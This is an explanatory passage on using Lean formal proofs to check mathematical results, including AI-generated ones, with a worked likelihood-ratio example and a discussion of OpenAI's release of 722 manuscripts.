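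Even a faithful translation may have to differ from the original. One theorem that the team formalised, from a 2025 combinatorics paper, is stated for every positive whole number $t$ and divides by $\log t$. The Lean version requires $t > 2$. Some restriction is necessary because $\log 1 = 0$, but a reader has to notice the change and decide whether it matters.

The same paper shows how formal proof can catch errors that people miss. It had appeared at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, but Theo found a counterexample to one of its supporting claims, so part of the published proof doesn't work. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that the theorem may still be true.

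Lean can therefore do much more to confirm a right result than to expose a wrong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system can produce a formal proof for 60% of its right results and for 0.3% of its wrong ones, because the formal statement contains an unnoticed mistake. Producing a proof has a likelihood ratio of $0.60 / 0.003 = 200$, which raises a reader's belief in a surprising result from 5% to about 91%. Failing to produce one has a ratio of $0.40 / 0.997 \approx 0.40$, which lowers a belief of 70% to about 48%. A reader who treats every result without a formal proof as false will reject many right ones.

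Formal proof is probably the best of these tools for stopping people from wrongly rejecting surprising results. A reader who doubts the conclusion can dispute only the statement, the definitions or the assumptions, not the reasoning. But nobody has measured whether people become more willing to accept a surprising result after Lean has checked it. Formal proof also works only for claims that people can state precisely. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software whose proof was sound but applied only if two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

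### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hasn't released. Many come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

As of 7 October, the manuscripts have been public for only a day, so mathematicians can't have checked more than a small part of them. At the pace of First Proof's second round, refereeing all 722 would take nearly 1,100 days of expert time. If a Lean proof covers a manuscript's main result, mathematicians can start with the formal statement and its assumptions. Otherwise, they have to work through the argument themselves.
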